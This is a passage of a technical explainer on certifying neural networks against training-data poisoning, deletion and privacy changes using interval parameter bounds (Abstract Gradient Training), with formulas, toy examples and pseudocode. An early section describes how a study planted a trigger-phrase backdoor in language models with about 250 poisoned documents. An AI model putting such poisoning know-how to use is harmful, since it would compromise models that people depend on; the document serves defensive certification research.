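# Certifying the dataset robustness and privacy of neural networks with verified parameter regions

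## What a certificate about training data claims

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often millions of them, until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Different examples would have produced different numbers, and so could have changed how the network behaves. A certificate about training data is a mathematical proof that some property of the trained model would have held even if the examples had been changed in any way within a stated limit. For instance, it might show that the model would still have classed a particular retinal scan as normal no matter which ten of its training labels had been wrong.

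Model owners may want such a proof because somebody may have tampered with the data (data poisoning), because a person may ask them to delete their records, or because they want to show that the model's answers reveal little about any one individual. Much of the work on this approach comes from Philip Sosnin, Matthew Wicker, Calvin Tsay and their collaborators at Imperial College London.

Modern training sets are too large for rigorous quality checks and often come from unvetted sources, as Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. Even a very small number of bad examples can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents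 into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

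Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest of these models was much smaller than frontier systems, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install something as complex as covert data theft. Still, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their percentage, and certificates about training data use the same unit: they give a guarantee for up to n altered examples. (Researchers have so far run the methods described below on much smaller networks than these.)

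Most defences against poisoning target known attacks, and attackers then look for ways around the defences. A certificate covers every change within the budget n, including attacks not yet invented.

### Training as a function of the data

Write the network as a function $f(x,\theta)$, where $x$ is an input and $\theta$ is the list of all its adjustable numbers, the parameters. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output $f(x,\theta)$ lies from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every parameter a little way against its gradient entry. In the minibatch version, which is the usual one, each step averages the gradients over a small batch $\mathcal{B}$ of examples:

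$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\theta^{(t-1)}),\,y\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, and $M(\mathcal{D})$ denotes the parameters it produces from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

An altered example changes the gradient in any step whose batch contains it. The problem is hard because that step then produces slightly different parameters, which change all the later gradients, including those of untouched examples.

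The example used below is a model with a single parameter $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. The training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the loss is half the squared error. One gradient step from $\theta=0$, with $\alpha=1$ and all four examples in the batch, moves $\theta$ to 2.5, the mean of the labels.

### Three kinds of change

The guarantee depends on which changes to the data it allows for. A perturbation model $\mathcal{T}$ specifies these changes by defining $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$, the set of all datasets that could have replaced $\mathcal{D}$. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026) uses three perturbation models.

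Under bounded changes, up to n examples may move, each by a limited amount. If $\mathcal{I}$ lists the positions of the altered examples, then $|\mathcal{I}|\le n$ and

$$\|x^{(i)}-\tilde{x}^{(i)}\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad\|y^{(i)}-\tilde{y}^{(i)}\|_q\le\nu\qquad\text{for every } i\in\mathcal{I}.$$

The double bars denote distance. With $p=\infty$, the condition on $x$ means that no feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, may change by more than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0$ and labels may switch class, the attacker can change only the labels. In the toy case, if one label may shift by up to 0.4, the trained parameter can be anywhere from 2.4 to 2.6.

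Removal takes out a set $\mathcal{S}$ of at most n examples and matches the situation of an owner who has to honour deletion requests:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}}=\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S},\qquad|\mathcal{S}|\le n.$$

Dropping one label from the toy dataset gives a mean of 2, 7/3, 8/3 or 3.

Substitution takes out up to n examples and puts in equally many arbitrary ones:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}}=(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S})\cup\tilde{\mathcal{S}},\qquad|\mathcal{S}|=|\tilde{\mathcal{S}}|\le n.$$

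This describes an attacker who can inject any data they like. Differential privacy, a formal standard for limiting what an output reveals about one person, must also cover this kind of change. In the toy case, one arbitrary label can move the mean to any number, so no finite bound exists unless the training procedure caps the influence of each example.

Sosnin and colleagues describe substitution as a generalisation of the other two. It includes every bounded change, but its formula keeps the dataset the same size, so it does not strictly include datasets that have lost examples. The 2024 paper defines an unbounded attacker who may add and/or remove up to n examples, which covers deletion.

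Training on every possible modified dataset is infeasible except in tiny problems. A dataset of 60,000 images has about $10^{41}$ subsets with ten images missing. If real-valued features can change within bounds, the number of possible datasets is infinite.

### From datasets to parameters

An older and much larger literature certifies a fixed model against altered inputs. Its proofs have to show that the prediction stays the same for every input in a small neighbourhood of $x$. A certificate about training data instead fixes the input and lets the model vary, and its proof has to account for the whole training run that produced the model. A backdoor attacker alters the training data and later adds a trigger to the input, so a certificate against backdoors has to let both the model and the input vary.

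The property the owner cares about can usually be expressed as keeping some quantity $J(\theta)$ below a threshold. A classifier gives each class a score (a logit) and predicts the class with the highest score, so $J$ could be the score of a rival class minus the score of the correct one. If $J$ is negative for every model that training could have produced, none of those models predicts the rival class. The certificate therefore has to bound the maximum of $J(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}))$ over all allowed datasets $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$.

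The central move is to stop searching over datasets. The reachable set is the exact set of parameters that training can produce under the allowed changes. A parameter region $\Theta$ is any set that encloses it:

$$M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\in\Theta\qquad\text{for every }\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D}).$$

Given such a region,

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})}J\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big)\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\theta).$$

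The bound follows from the definition of $\Theta$. For any allowed dataset $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$, the parameters $M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})$ lie in $\Theta$, so $J(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}))$ cannot exceed the largest value of $J$ on $\Theta$. This includes the worst allowed dataset.

The inequality is elementary, but it replaces a problem about datasets and training with one about a single network whose parameters vary within a known set. Methods for bounding such a network already existed. The region also does not depend on $J$, so an owner can compute it once and use it for any later test input and any property.

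The hard part is finding a good $\Theta$. The set of all possible parameter values satisfies the definition but gives no useful guarantee. The reachable set would be ideal, but Sosnin and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable for all but the simplest models. Their framework, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), instead computes a region that encloses the reachable set without including every possible value, and updates it at each step of gradient descent. In the simplest version, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

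### What a successful check establishes

A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. The inequality above makes the region method sound. The method is generally not complete, because the region may contain parameters that no allowed dataset would produce.

In the toy case with one label removed, the reachable set consists of the four means listed earlier and 2.5, the mean of the untouched data. The tightest interval around it is [2, 3]. Suppose a cruder calculation returns [1.8, 3.2]. That region is still valid, and it proves that $\theta$ stays above 1.5. It does not prove that $\theta$ stays above 1.9, although this is true. A failed check is therefore no evidence that a successful attack exists, because the bounds may be loose. Sosnin and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that are sound and complete, and use "certification"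 for those that are only sound.

A prediction on an input $x$ is certified stable if $f(x,\theta)$ gives the same class for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$, and certified correct if that class is also the true label. A prediction can be stable and wrong, in which case the certificate shows only that the allowed data changes did not cause the error. The check uses bounds on each class's score over $\Theta$. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is stable. A stable prediction can still fail this test, because the two extremes may occur at different points in $\Theta$. The certified accuracy is the share of test points with certified correct predictions, and no allowed change to the training data can push the model's accuracy on the test points below it.

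To keep the calculation tractable, AGT applies the budget to each batch separately, so its guarantee covers up to n altered examples per batch. Across the whole dataset, the guarantee can still safely be claimed for only n altered examples in total, because they could all fall into the same batch.

### One training run, one seed

A random seed normally determines a network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the training examples, so two runs on identical data with different seeds give different networks. AGT excludes this variation by assuming that the altered run has the same initial parameters as the original, processes the examples in the same order, and uses the same hyperparameters (learning rate, batch size, number of steps). Sosnin and colleagues state that their certificates are valid only under these assumptions. The assumptions can be relaxed, but this requires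 more computation and gives looser bounds.

A certificate for one seed thus guarantees that the property would still hold for that run if anyone had changed up to n examples in the allowed way beforehand. This is a strong guarantee against poisoning because Sosnin and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the architecture, the initialisation and the data order, so it also covers attacks designed around that particular seed.

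A certificate for one seed does not guarantee that a model trained from another seed would make the same prediction, or that its prediction would be certifiable, because each seed has its own parameter region. This matters most for deletion. AGT models removal by leaving gaps where the deleted examples were and keeping the remaining ones in their original batches. If an owner deletes ten records, reshuffles the rest and retrains from a new starting point, the certificate does not cover the resulting model. The certificate also assumes fixed hyperparameters. But practitioners often choose the learning rate by testing what works on their data, and altered examples in that data could change the choice.

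### Where the idea came from

The idea of certifying a whole set of networks at once comes from work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for computing a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from such a distribution behaves safely on every input in some range. The algorithm draws a weight vector at random, puts a box around it, and checks whether every network in the box is safe. It repeats this many times and adds up the probability of the boxes that pass.

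The check uses interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the network layer by layer. Since weights and inputs both vary, each layer multiplies one interval by another, and the smallest and largest products each occur at one of the four combinations of endpoints. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the method proved lower bounds between 0.97 and 0.9999 for four safety properties. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it certified a safety probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images.

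The 2020 algorithm can use any boxes that fit inside the set of safe weights, whereas a parameter region must contain all the weights that training could produce, safe or not. Once the region exists, though, the same kind of check applies to it.

Finding the region also requires bounds on gradients, since every training step uses them. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) developed an important part of this in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, where they wanted to prove that small changes to the input or the weights could not much distort explanations based on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They carried intervals forwards through the network and then backwards through the gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Their bounds are sound but not complete. AGT extends the backward calculation to gradients with respect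 to the parameters, which the update formula needs. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, describe the same progression from certified weight regions in Bayesian networks, through bounds on derivatives, to robustness and privacy for datasets. Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 method followed a training run, where each step has to start from the region that the previous step produced.

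## How interval bounds follow every possible training run

Interval AGT trains a network in the usual way and also keeps a lower limit $\theta_L$ and an upper limit $\theta_U$ for each parameter. At the start, both limits equal the parameter's initial value, since every possible run begins there. Each gradient step then moves the limits so that they still enclose the parameters of every possible run. This requires gradient bounds that hold for all parameters between the current limits and for every change the perturbation model allows in the current batch. Sosnin and colleagues compute these bounds for each example and then combine them.

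### Bounding the gradient of one example

A feed-forward network with $K$ layers computes

$$\hat z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}z^{(k-1)}+c^{(k)},\qquad z^{(k)}=\sigma\big(\hat z^{(k)}\big),$$

starting from $z^{(0)}=x$ and ending with the output $\hat y=\hat z^{(K)}$. The matrix $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights of layer $k$, and $c^{(k)}$ holds its biases (constant offsets). The function $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.

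In AGT, every weight and bias is an interval. Under bounded changes, each input feature is also an interval, from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$. Under removal and substitution, the inputs and labels of the original examples stay fixed, so all the uncertainty in their gradients comes from the parameters. Sosnin and colleagues use the same box of inputs even when $\epsilon$ limits another distance, such as Euclidean distance. The resulting bounds are valid but looser than necessary. For an image with 784 pixels, the corners of the box lie 28 times as far from the original as the Euclidean limit allows.

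Each layer therefore multiplies a matrix of intervals by a vector of intervals. In their 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues do this with an algorithm by Siegfried Rump, which writes each interval as a midpoint and a radius. If $A$ has midpoint $A_\mu$ and radius $A_r$, and $B$ has midpoint $B_\mu$ and radius $B_r$, then every possible product lies within

$$A_\mu B_\mu\;\pm\;\big(|A_\mu|B_r+A_r|B_\mu|+A_rB_r\big).$$

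The formula uses four ordinary matrix products, so interval arithmetic takes about four times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic. The resulting interval can be up to 1.5 times as wide as the true range. For [0, 2] times [0, 2], the formula gives [−2, 4], but the products range only from 0 to 4. The ReLU is simpler to bound because it never decreases as its input grows. Applying it to both limits of the input gives the limits of the output.

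The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the squared error $(\hat y-y)^2$, the derivative is $2(\hat y-y)$. It lies between $2(\hat y_L-y_U)$ and $2(\hat y_U-y_L)$, where L and U mark lower and upper limits. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, which converts the class scores into probabilities $p_i$ with the softmax function. The derivative for class $i$ is then $p_i-1$ if $i$ is the correct class and $p_i$ otherwise. Each probability rises with its own score and falls as the others rise, so

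$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\hat y_{j,U}-\hat y_{i,L})}\;\le\;p_i\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\hat y_{j,L}-\hat y_{i,U})}.$$

If an attacker can flip the label to any class, the derivative for class $i$ can lie anywhere from $p_{i,L}-1$ to $p_{i,U}$, because any class might be the one marked correct. If the attacker can only swap certain classes, only those classes need the wider interval.

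Backpropagation carries the derivative back through the layers. Write $g^{(k)}$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat z^{(k)}$, so that $g^{(K)}$ is the derivative just bounded. Each earlier layer follows from the one after it:

$$g^{(k-1)}=\sigma'\big(\hat z^{(k-1)}\big)\circ\Big(\big(W^{(k)}\big)^{\top}g^{(k)}\Big).$$

The gradients for the weights and biases of layer $k$ are then

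$$\nabla_{W^{(k)}}\mathcal L=g^{(k)}\big(z^{(k-1)}\big)^{\top}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla_{c^{(k)}}\mathcal L=g^{(k)}.$$

The circle means multiplication entry by entry. AGT evaluates all three formulas with intervals and reuses the limits on $z$ and $\hat z$ from the forward pass. The ReLU's derivative $\sigma'$ is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a neuron's input interval contains both negative and positive values, some parameters in the region would switch the neuron on and others would switch it off, so its derivative gets the interval [0, 1]. The last two formulas give the lower limit $\delta_L^{(i)}$ and upper limit $\delta_U^{(i)}$ that the update needs on the gradient entry of every parameter for the $i$th example.

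### Combining the examples in a batch

The update uses the average gradient over the batch. Letting every example in the batch change at once would give a valid but crude bound. Sosnin and colleagues get tighter bounds by letting at most n examples per batch change, with a separate combination rule for each perturbation model.

In a small example, the model is $f(x,\theta)=\theta x$, with one parameter and the squared loss, and the training points $(x,y)$ are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 4). The gradient for a point is $2x(\theta x-y)$, so at $\theta=0$ the four gradients are −2, −4, −8 and −16. Their mean is −7.5, and a step of size 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.75.

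Under removal, the average of the remaining gradients is highest when the n lowest are missing and lowest when the n highest are missing. Write $\mathrm{Top}_m$ for the sum of the $m$ largest values and $\mathrm{Bot}_m$ for the sum of the $m$ smallest, taken separately for each parameter. For a batch of $b$ examples, the average gradient then lies between

$$\Delta_L=\frac{1}{b-n}\,\mathrm{Bot}_{b-n}\big\{\delta_L^{(i)}\big\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta_U=\frac{1}{b-n}\,\mathrm{Top}_{b-n}\big\{\delta_U^{(i)}\big\}.$$

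The bounds also cover the removal of fewer than n examples, because dropping the lowest (most negative) entry never lowers an average. The theorem as stated sorts the entries by magnitude, but its proof sorts them by signed value. Sorting by magnitude can give false bounds when gradients are negative. If one of the four toy points may be missing, dropping −16 gives a mean of −4.67 and dropping −2 gives −9.33, so $\theta$ lies in [0.467, 0.933] after the step.

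Substitution allows no such rule in ordinary training, since one arbitrary example can move the average gradient to any value. AGT therefore requires a training procedure that cuts off every entry of every per-example gradient at $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. An arbitrary new example can then add at most $\kappa$ to the sum and subtract at most $\kappa$ from it. In the worst case, the n lowest entries disappear and n entries of $\kappa$ take their place:

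$$\Delta_L=\frac1b\Big(\mathrm{Bot}_{b-n}\big\{\delta_L^{(i)}\big\}-n\kappa\Big),\qquad\Delta_U=\frac1b\Big(\mathrm{Top}_{b-n}\big\{\delta_U^{(i)}\big\}+n\kappa\Big),$$

where the $\delta$ limits now refer to clipped gradients. With $\kappa=10$, the toy gradient of −16 becomes −10. If an attacker may substitute one point, the average lies between −8 and −1, and $\theta$ ends up in [0.1, 0.8].

Clipping changes the model even if nobody has tampered with the data. In the toy problem, the first step with clipping moves $\theta$ to 0.6 instead of 0.75. The certificate holds only for the clipped procedure, so an owner who wants protection against substitution has to train with clipping. According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, the guarantees require no modification of the learning algorithm, but this is not true for arbitrary injected data.

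*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same entry-by-entry clipping. Most private training methods instead shrink the whole gradient vector when its length exceeds a threshold. Clipping each entry separately suits interval arithmetic better, because the bounds on a clipped entry depend only on that entry's original bounds, whereas the shrinking factor depends on all the entries.

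Their combination rule allows different numbers of additions and removals. If up to $k_a$ examples may join the batch and up to $k_r$ may leave it, the upper limit is

$$\Delta_U=\frac{1}{b-k_r+k_a}\Big(\mathrm{Top}_{b-k_r}\big\{\delta_U^{(i)}\big\}+k_a\kappa\Big),$$

and the lower limit mirrors it. Setting $k_a=0$ gives the removal rule, and setting $k_a=k_r=n$ gives the substitution rule. The bound also holds for batches that lose examples and gain none, because adding an entry of $\kappa$ never lowers the average. The substitution rule thus covers deletion as well, even though the formal definition of substitution keeps the dataset the same size.

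Under bounded changes, tampering has a limited effect, so clipping is optional. AGT calculates two sets of limits for each example. With the original input and label it gets $\delta_L^{(i)}$ and $\delta_U^{(i)}$, and with the input and label as intervals it gets the wider limits $\tilde\delta_L^{(i)}$ and $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}$. The difference $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}$ is the extra amount that tampering with example $i$ can add to the upper limit. The rule includes the n largest of these extra amounts:

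$$\Delta_U=\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b}\delta_U^{(i)}+\mathrm{Top}_{n}\big\{\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}\big\}\Big),\qquad\Delta_L=\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b}\delta_L^{(i)}+\mathrm{Bot}_{n}\big\{\tilde\delta_L^{(i)}-\delta_L^{(i)}\big\}\Big).$$

Shifting one label in the toy dataset by up to 0.5 changes that point's gradient at $\theta=0$ by at most 1 if $x=1$ and at most 2 if $x=2$. The sum of the gradients then lies between −32 and −28, so the update moves $\theta$ to a value in [0.7, 0.8].

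The 2024 version of this rule can underestimate how far an attacker can shift the sum of the gradients. It lets the attacker change n inputs and m labels, which may belong to different examples, but includes only the max(n, m) largest extra amounts. Suppose that n = m = 1, all changes are at most 0.1, and the batch contains the points (0, 10) and (10, 0). At $\theta=0$, an attacker can shift the sum by 2 through the first point's input and by another 2 through the second point's label, for a total of 4. The rule allows for a shift of only 2.02, the most an attacker can achieve by changing both the input and the label of a single point. The 2025 version instead lets the attacker change both the inputs and the labels of n examples, and the rule is correct for that attacker.

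### The algorithm and its proof

The whole procedure looks like this:

```
input:  batches in a fixed order, initial parameters θ0,
        learning rate α, perturbation model with budget n

θ ← θ0;  θL ← θ0;  θU ← θ0
for each batch, in order:
    take an ordinary gradient step on θ (clipped, if clipping is in use)
    for each example i in the batch:
        bound the forward pass for all parameters in [θL, θU]
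        bound the derivative of the loss with respect to the output
        bound the backward pass, giving δL(i) and δU(i)
        under bounded changes: repeat with input and label as intervals
        if clipping is in use: clip all the limits at −κ and κ
    combine the limits with the rule for the perturbation model,
        giving ΔL and ΔU
    θL, θU ← θL − α·ΔU, θU − α·ΔL
return θ and the region [θL, θU]
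```

The last line of the loop swaps the limits because gradient descent subtracts the gradient: the largest gradient leads to the smallest parameter.

Sosnin and colleagues and Wicker and colleagues both prove by induction that the region is valid. Take any allowed dataset and follow its training run. Before the first step, its parameters equal the shared initial values, so they lie in the region. Now suppose that its parameters $\tilde\theta$ lie between $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$ after some number of steps. At most n examples in the next batch differ from the originals. Interval arithmetic guarantees that the gradient of every unchanged example at $\tilde\theta$ lies between its two limits, and the combination rule allows for the worst that n changes can do. The run's average gradient $\tilde\Delta$ therefore lies between $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, and

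$$\theta_L-\alpha\Delta_U\;\le\;\tilde\theta-\alpha\tilde\Delta\;\le\;\theta_U-\alpha\Delta_L.$$

The middle expression is the run's next set of parameters, and the outer ones are the region's new limits, so the parameters stay inside the region at every step, including the last.

The proof uses all the assumptions about fixed training. The shared initialisation provides the starting point, the shared order ensures that at most n examples in a batch differ, and the shared hyperparameters keep $\alpha$ the same in every run. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors. The written proofs are for plain gradient descent, although Sosnin and colleagues say the approach works for any method based on first derivatives, including Adam.

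### A run small enough to check

In the toy problem with one removable point, the first step gave the interval [0.467, 0.933] for $\theta$. The gradient $2x^2\theta-2xy$ rises with $\theta$, so its smallest and largest values in the second step are at the two ends of this interval.

| Point | Gradient | Lower limit (θ = 0.467) | Upper limit (θ = 0.933) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2θ − 2 | −1.067 | −0.133 |
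| (1, 2) | 2θ − 4 | −3.067 | −2.133 |
| (2, 2) | 8θ − 8 | −4.267 | −0.533 |
| (2, 4) | 8θ − 16 | −12.267 | −8.533 |

For the lower limit of the average, the removal rule drops −1.067 from the third column, and the other three values average −6.533. For the upper limit, it drops −8.533 from the last column, and the rest average −0.933. With a step size of 0.1, the new lower limit for $\theta$ is 0.467 + 0.093 = 0.560, and the new upper limit is 0.933 + 0.653 = 1.587.

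There are only five allowed datasets, so retraining on each of them gives the exact answer.

| Missing point | θ after step 1 | θ after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.750 | 1.125 |
| (1, 1) | 0.933 | 1.307 |
| (1, 2) | 0.867 | 1.213 |
| (2, 2) | 0.733 | 1.173 |
| (2, 4) | 0.467 | 0.747 |

After the first step, the smallest and largest true values match the ends of the interval exactly. After the second, the true values run from 0.747 to 1.307, while AGT gives [0.560, 1.587], an interval almost twice as wide.

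The whole gap arises because AGT doesn't track how one step depends on the previous one. To find the lower limit, AGT starts from $\theta=0.467$, which is possible only if (2, 4) is missing. It then subtracts a gradient calculated at $\theta=0.933$, which is possible only if (1, 1) is missing, so no single run has both values. Using 0.467 for both the starting point and the gradient would give 0.747, the exact answer. The upper limit has the same problem with the two values swapped.

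This error compounds. Without the point (2, 4), each step replaces $\theta$ with $0.6\,\theta+0.467$, so two runs a distance $d$ apart are only $0.6d$ apart after one step. Interval arithmetic instead pairs the lowest $\theta$ with the gradient at the highest, and the highest $\theta$ with the gradient at the lowest, so a distance of $d$ grows to $1.4d$. In general, each step adds $\alpha(\Delta_U-\Delta_L)$ to the width of a parameter's interval, so the width can never shrink. After a third step, the exact range in the toy problem is [0.915, 1.456], and AGT gives [0.392, 2.184]. With further training, the exact range settles at [1.167, 1.833], while the AGT interval becomes at least 1.6 times as wide with every step.

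Clipping limits this growth because clipped averages always lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so a step can add at most $2\alpha\kappa$ to the width. This helps explain why Sosnin and colleagues sometimes clip gradients even under bounded changes, where soundness does not require it. They found that clipping can tighten the bounds with little loss of training performance.

### Other causes of looseness

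Real networks have many parameters, and AGT picks the worst examples for each one separately. Suppose the toy model also has an offset $c$, so $f=\theta x+c$, and $c$ starts at zero. If one point may be missing, the first step gives $\theta$ in [0.467, 0.933] and $c$ in [0.333, 0.533]. All four limits are exact, but $\theta=0.933$ requires removing (1, 1) and $c=0.333$ requires removing (2, 4), so no allowed dataset produces both. The box still contains that combination, which can prevent certification. At $x=-1$, the five possible models all give negative outputs, between −0.4 and −0.133. Over the box, the output ranges from −0.6 to 0.067, so AGT cannot certify that it is negative. Sosnin and colleagues point out that in a large network, the worst examples for one parameter are unlikely to be the worst for all the others.

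AGT also applies the full budget to every batch. Suppose that the original toy model, without the offset, trains on (1, 1) and (1, 2) in its first batch and on (2, 2) and (2, 4) in its second. If one point in total may be missing, the final $\theta$ lies between 0.86 and 1.66. If one point may be missing from each batch, the exact range becomes [0.84, 1.68]. AGT gives [0.68, 1.84], so most of the extra width again comes from losing the dependence between steps. The repeated budget matters more in long runs. With a budget of 20 and 200 batches, the calculation allows for 4,000 changed examples, but the certificate is only guaranteed to hold for 20. When training passes through the data several times, the calculation also allows an example to be missing in one pass and present in the next.

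Classifying into many classes loosens the bounds further. Suppose ten classes each have a score between −1 and 1. The softmax bounds then put each class's probability between 0.015 and 0.45. Each limit is attainable by itself, but the ten upper limits add up to about 4.5, while probabilities must add up to 1. The backward pass treats the ten intervals as independent and multiplies them by the interval weights of every layer. As a result, Sosnin and colleagues get weaker guarantees for many classes than for regression or two-class classification.

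Within each step, AGT bounds every example separately, so the limits for different examples may come from different parameter values. Depth weakens the bounds further, because every layer multiplies intervals by intervals. According to the 2024 poisoning paper, the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, while Wicker and colleagues describe the weakening as faster than linear.

Larger batches help because a fixed number of altered examples then has less influence on the average. Wicker and colleagues tested batch sizes on American Express data about credit-card defaults, with 5.5 million records. For at least 95% of test predictions to be certifiably stable with a budget of 50, a four-layer network needed batches of more than a million records. Sosnin and colleagues also found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. These settings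 can reduce accuracy, so the looseness of the bounds also affects which models an owner can certify. Mixed-integer programming, the approach in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), can keep the dependences that intervals lose, but it takes far more computation.

### A tighter forward pass

AGT can also bound the forward pass with a modified version of CROWN, an algorithm that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 for networks with fixed weights. CROWN encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines and traces these lines back through the layers to bound the output with linear functions of the input. This preserves some cancellations that plain intervals lose. For example, if two neurons both output $x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, plain intervals give [−1, 1], while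 the linear expressions cancel to 0.

An upper bound on the output uses a neuron's upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. With interval weights, a coefficient may have either sign, and then neither line is guaranteed to give a valid bound. Sosnin and colleagues replace such a neuron's lines with a constant bound.

This version of CROWN can give looser bounds than plain intervals, because the width of a product of several interval matrices depends on the order of multiplication. CROWN works backwards from the output, while interval bound propagation works forwards from the input. Sosnin and colleagues found that CROWN tended to be tighter for deeper networks, but that plain intervals could be tighter for smaller ones. In their experiments, they computed both and kept the tighter limit for each quantity. They used only plain intervals for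 the backward pass, because linear bounds on the softmax function can be orders of magnitude looser than the obvious limits of 0 and 1.

### Running cost

With plain intervals, the forward and backward passes take roughly four times as much arithmetic as usual. The combination rules add little, since finding the largest or smallest entries takes time proportional to the batch size and runs well in parallel on graphics processors. Measured times are often lower than the arithmetic suggests. Sosnin and colleagues report that interval AGT typically adds "less than a 2x runtime overhead" to standard training. Wicker and colleagues found that training with AGT took 2 to 4 times as long as ordinary training. In one of their tests, a small classifier of film reviews took about 55 seconds to train with AGT and 25 seconds without it. The two reports are compatible if the first counts only the added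 time as overhead. Each budget n needs its own run, so an owner who wants certificates for ten budgets must train with AGT ten times.

CROWN takes more computation than plain intervals. For a network with $m$ layers of $w$ neurons and $w$ outputs, the work per example grows in proportion to $mw^2$ with plain intervals, as in ordinary training, but to $m^2w^3$ with CROWN.

Intervals are still used despite their looseness because they take little compute. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used AGT in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (October 2026) to bound how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. They calculated how far the loss could change if someone replaced training examples. Their result is finite only if the parameter region is bounded, which AGT checks as part of the calculation.

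### When the order of the data is not fixed

Both 2024 papers mention that the assumption of a fixed order can be dropped by taking the highest and lowest gradient limits over the whole dataset instead of the current batch. The bounds then hold whichever examples a batch contains, but they are far looser. In the toy problem with batches of two, the first average gradient could be anything from −12 to −3 even with unaltered data, and $\theta$ could land anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2. Each step would also need gradient limits for every example in the dataset.

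Sosnin and colleagues also suggest a way to cover more poisoned examples when the attacker does not know the order of the training data. The certificate still applies to the order that training actually used, but the poisoned examples are spread at random over the batches. Any one batch is unlikely to get far more than its share, so a budget per batch can cover a much larger total. For example, suppose that 1,000 poisoned examples fall at random into 200 equally large batches, and that training passes through the data once. Each batch gets five on average, and the chance that any batch gets more than 20 is below one in 50,000. A certificate with a budget of 20 per batch would therefore cover all 1,000 with near certainty. If the attacker can influence the order of the data, this calculation no longer holds, but the certificate still covers up to 20 poisoned examples in total with complete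 certainty.

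## Checking the bounds against exact answers on small problems

When interval AGT fails to certify a prediction, either the bounds are too loose or a damaging change to the data exists, and we need an exact answer to tell which. Retraining on every allowed dataset gave that answer in the toy problem. This is also feasible on a real dataset if an attacker can flip only one label, because it takes one extra run per training point. There are too many possible datasets to do this when the attacker can flip more labels or shift features. Sosnin and colleagues therefore describe every possible training run in a single optimisation program and use a general-purpose solver to find the extreme parameter values.

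### A training run as a mixed-integer program

An optimisation program has variables, constraints on them, and an objective to minimise or maximise. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers (here always 0 or 1), and the rest can be any real number. Solvers can find the exact optimum of such programs, but the problem is NP-hard in general, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

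The program has one binary variable $s_i$ for each training point, which equals 1 if the attacker changes that point. The budget is then a single constraint, $\sum_i s_i\le n$. Under bounded changes, the altered features $\tilde x^{(i)}$ must satisfy

$$x^{(i)}-\epsilon s_i\;\le\;\tilde x^{(i)}\;\le\;x^{(i)}+\epsilon s_i,$$

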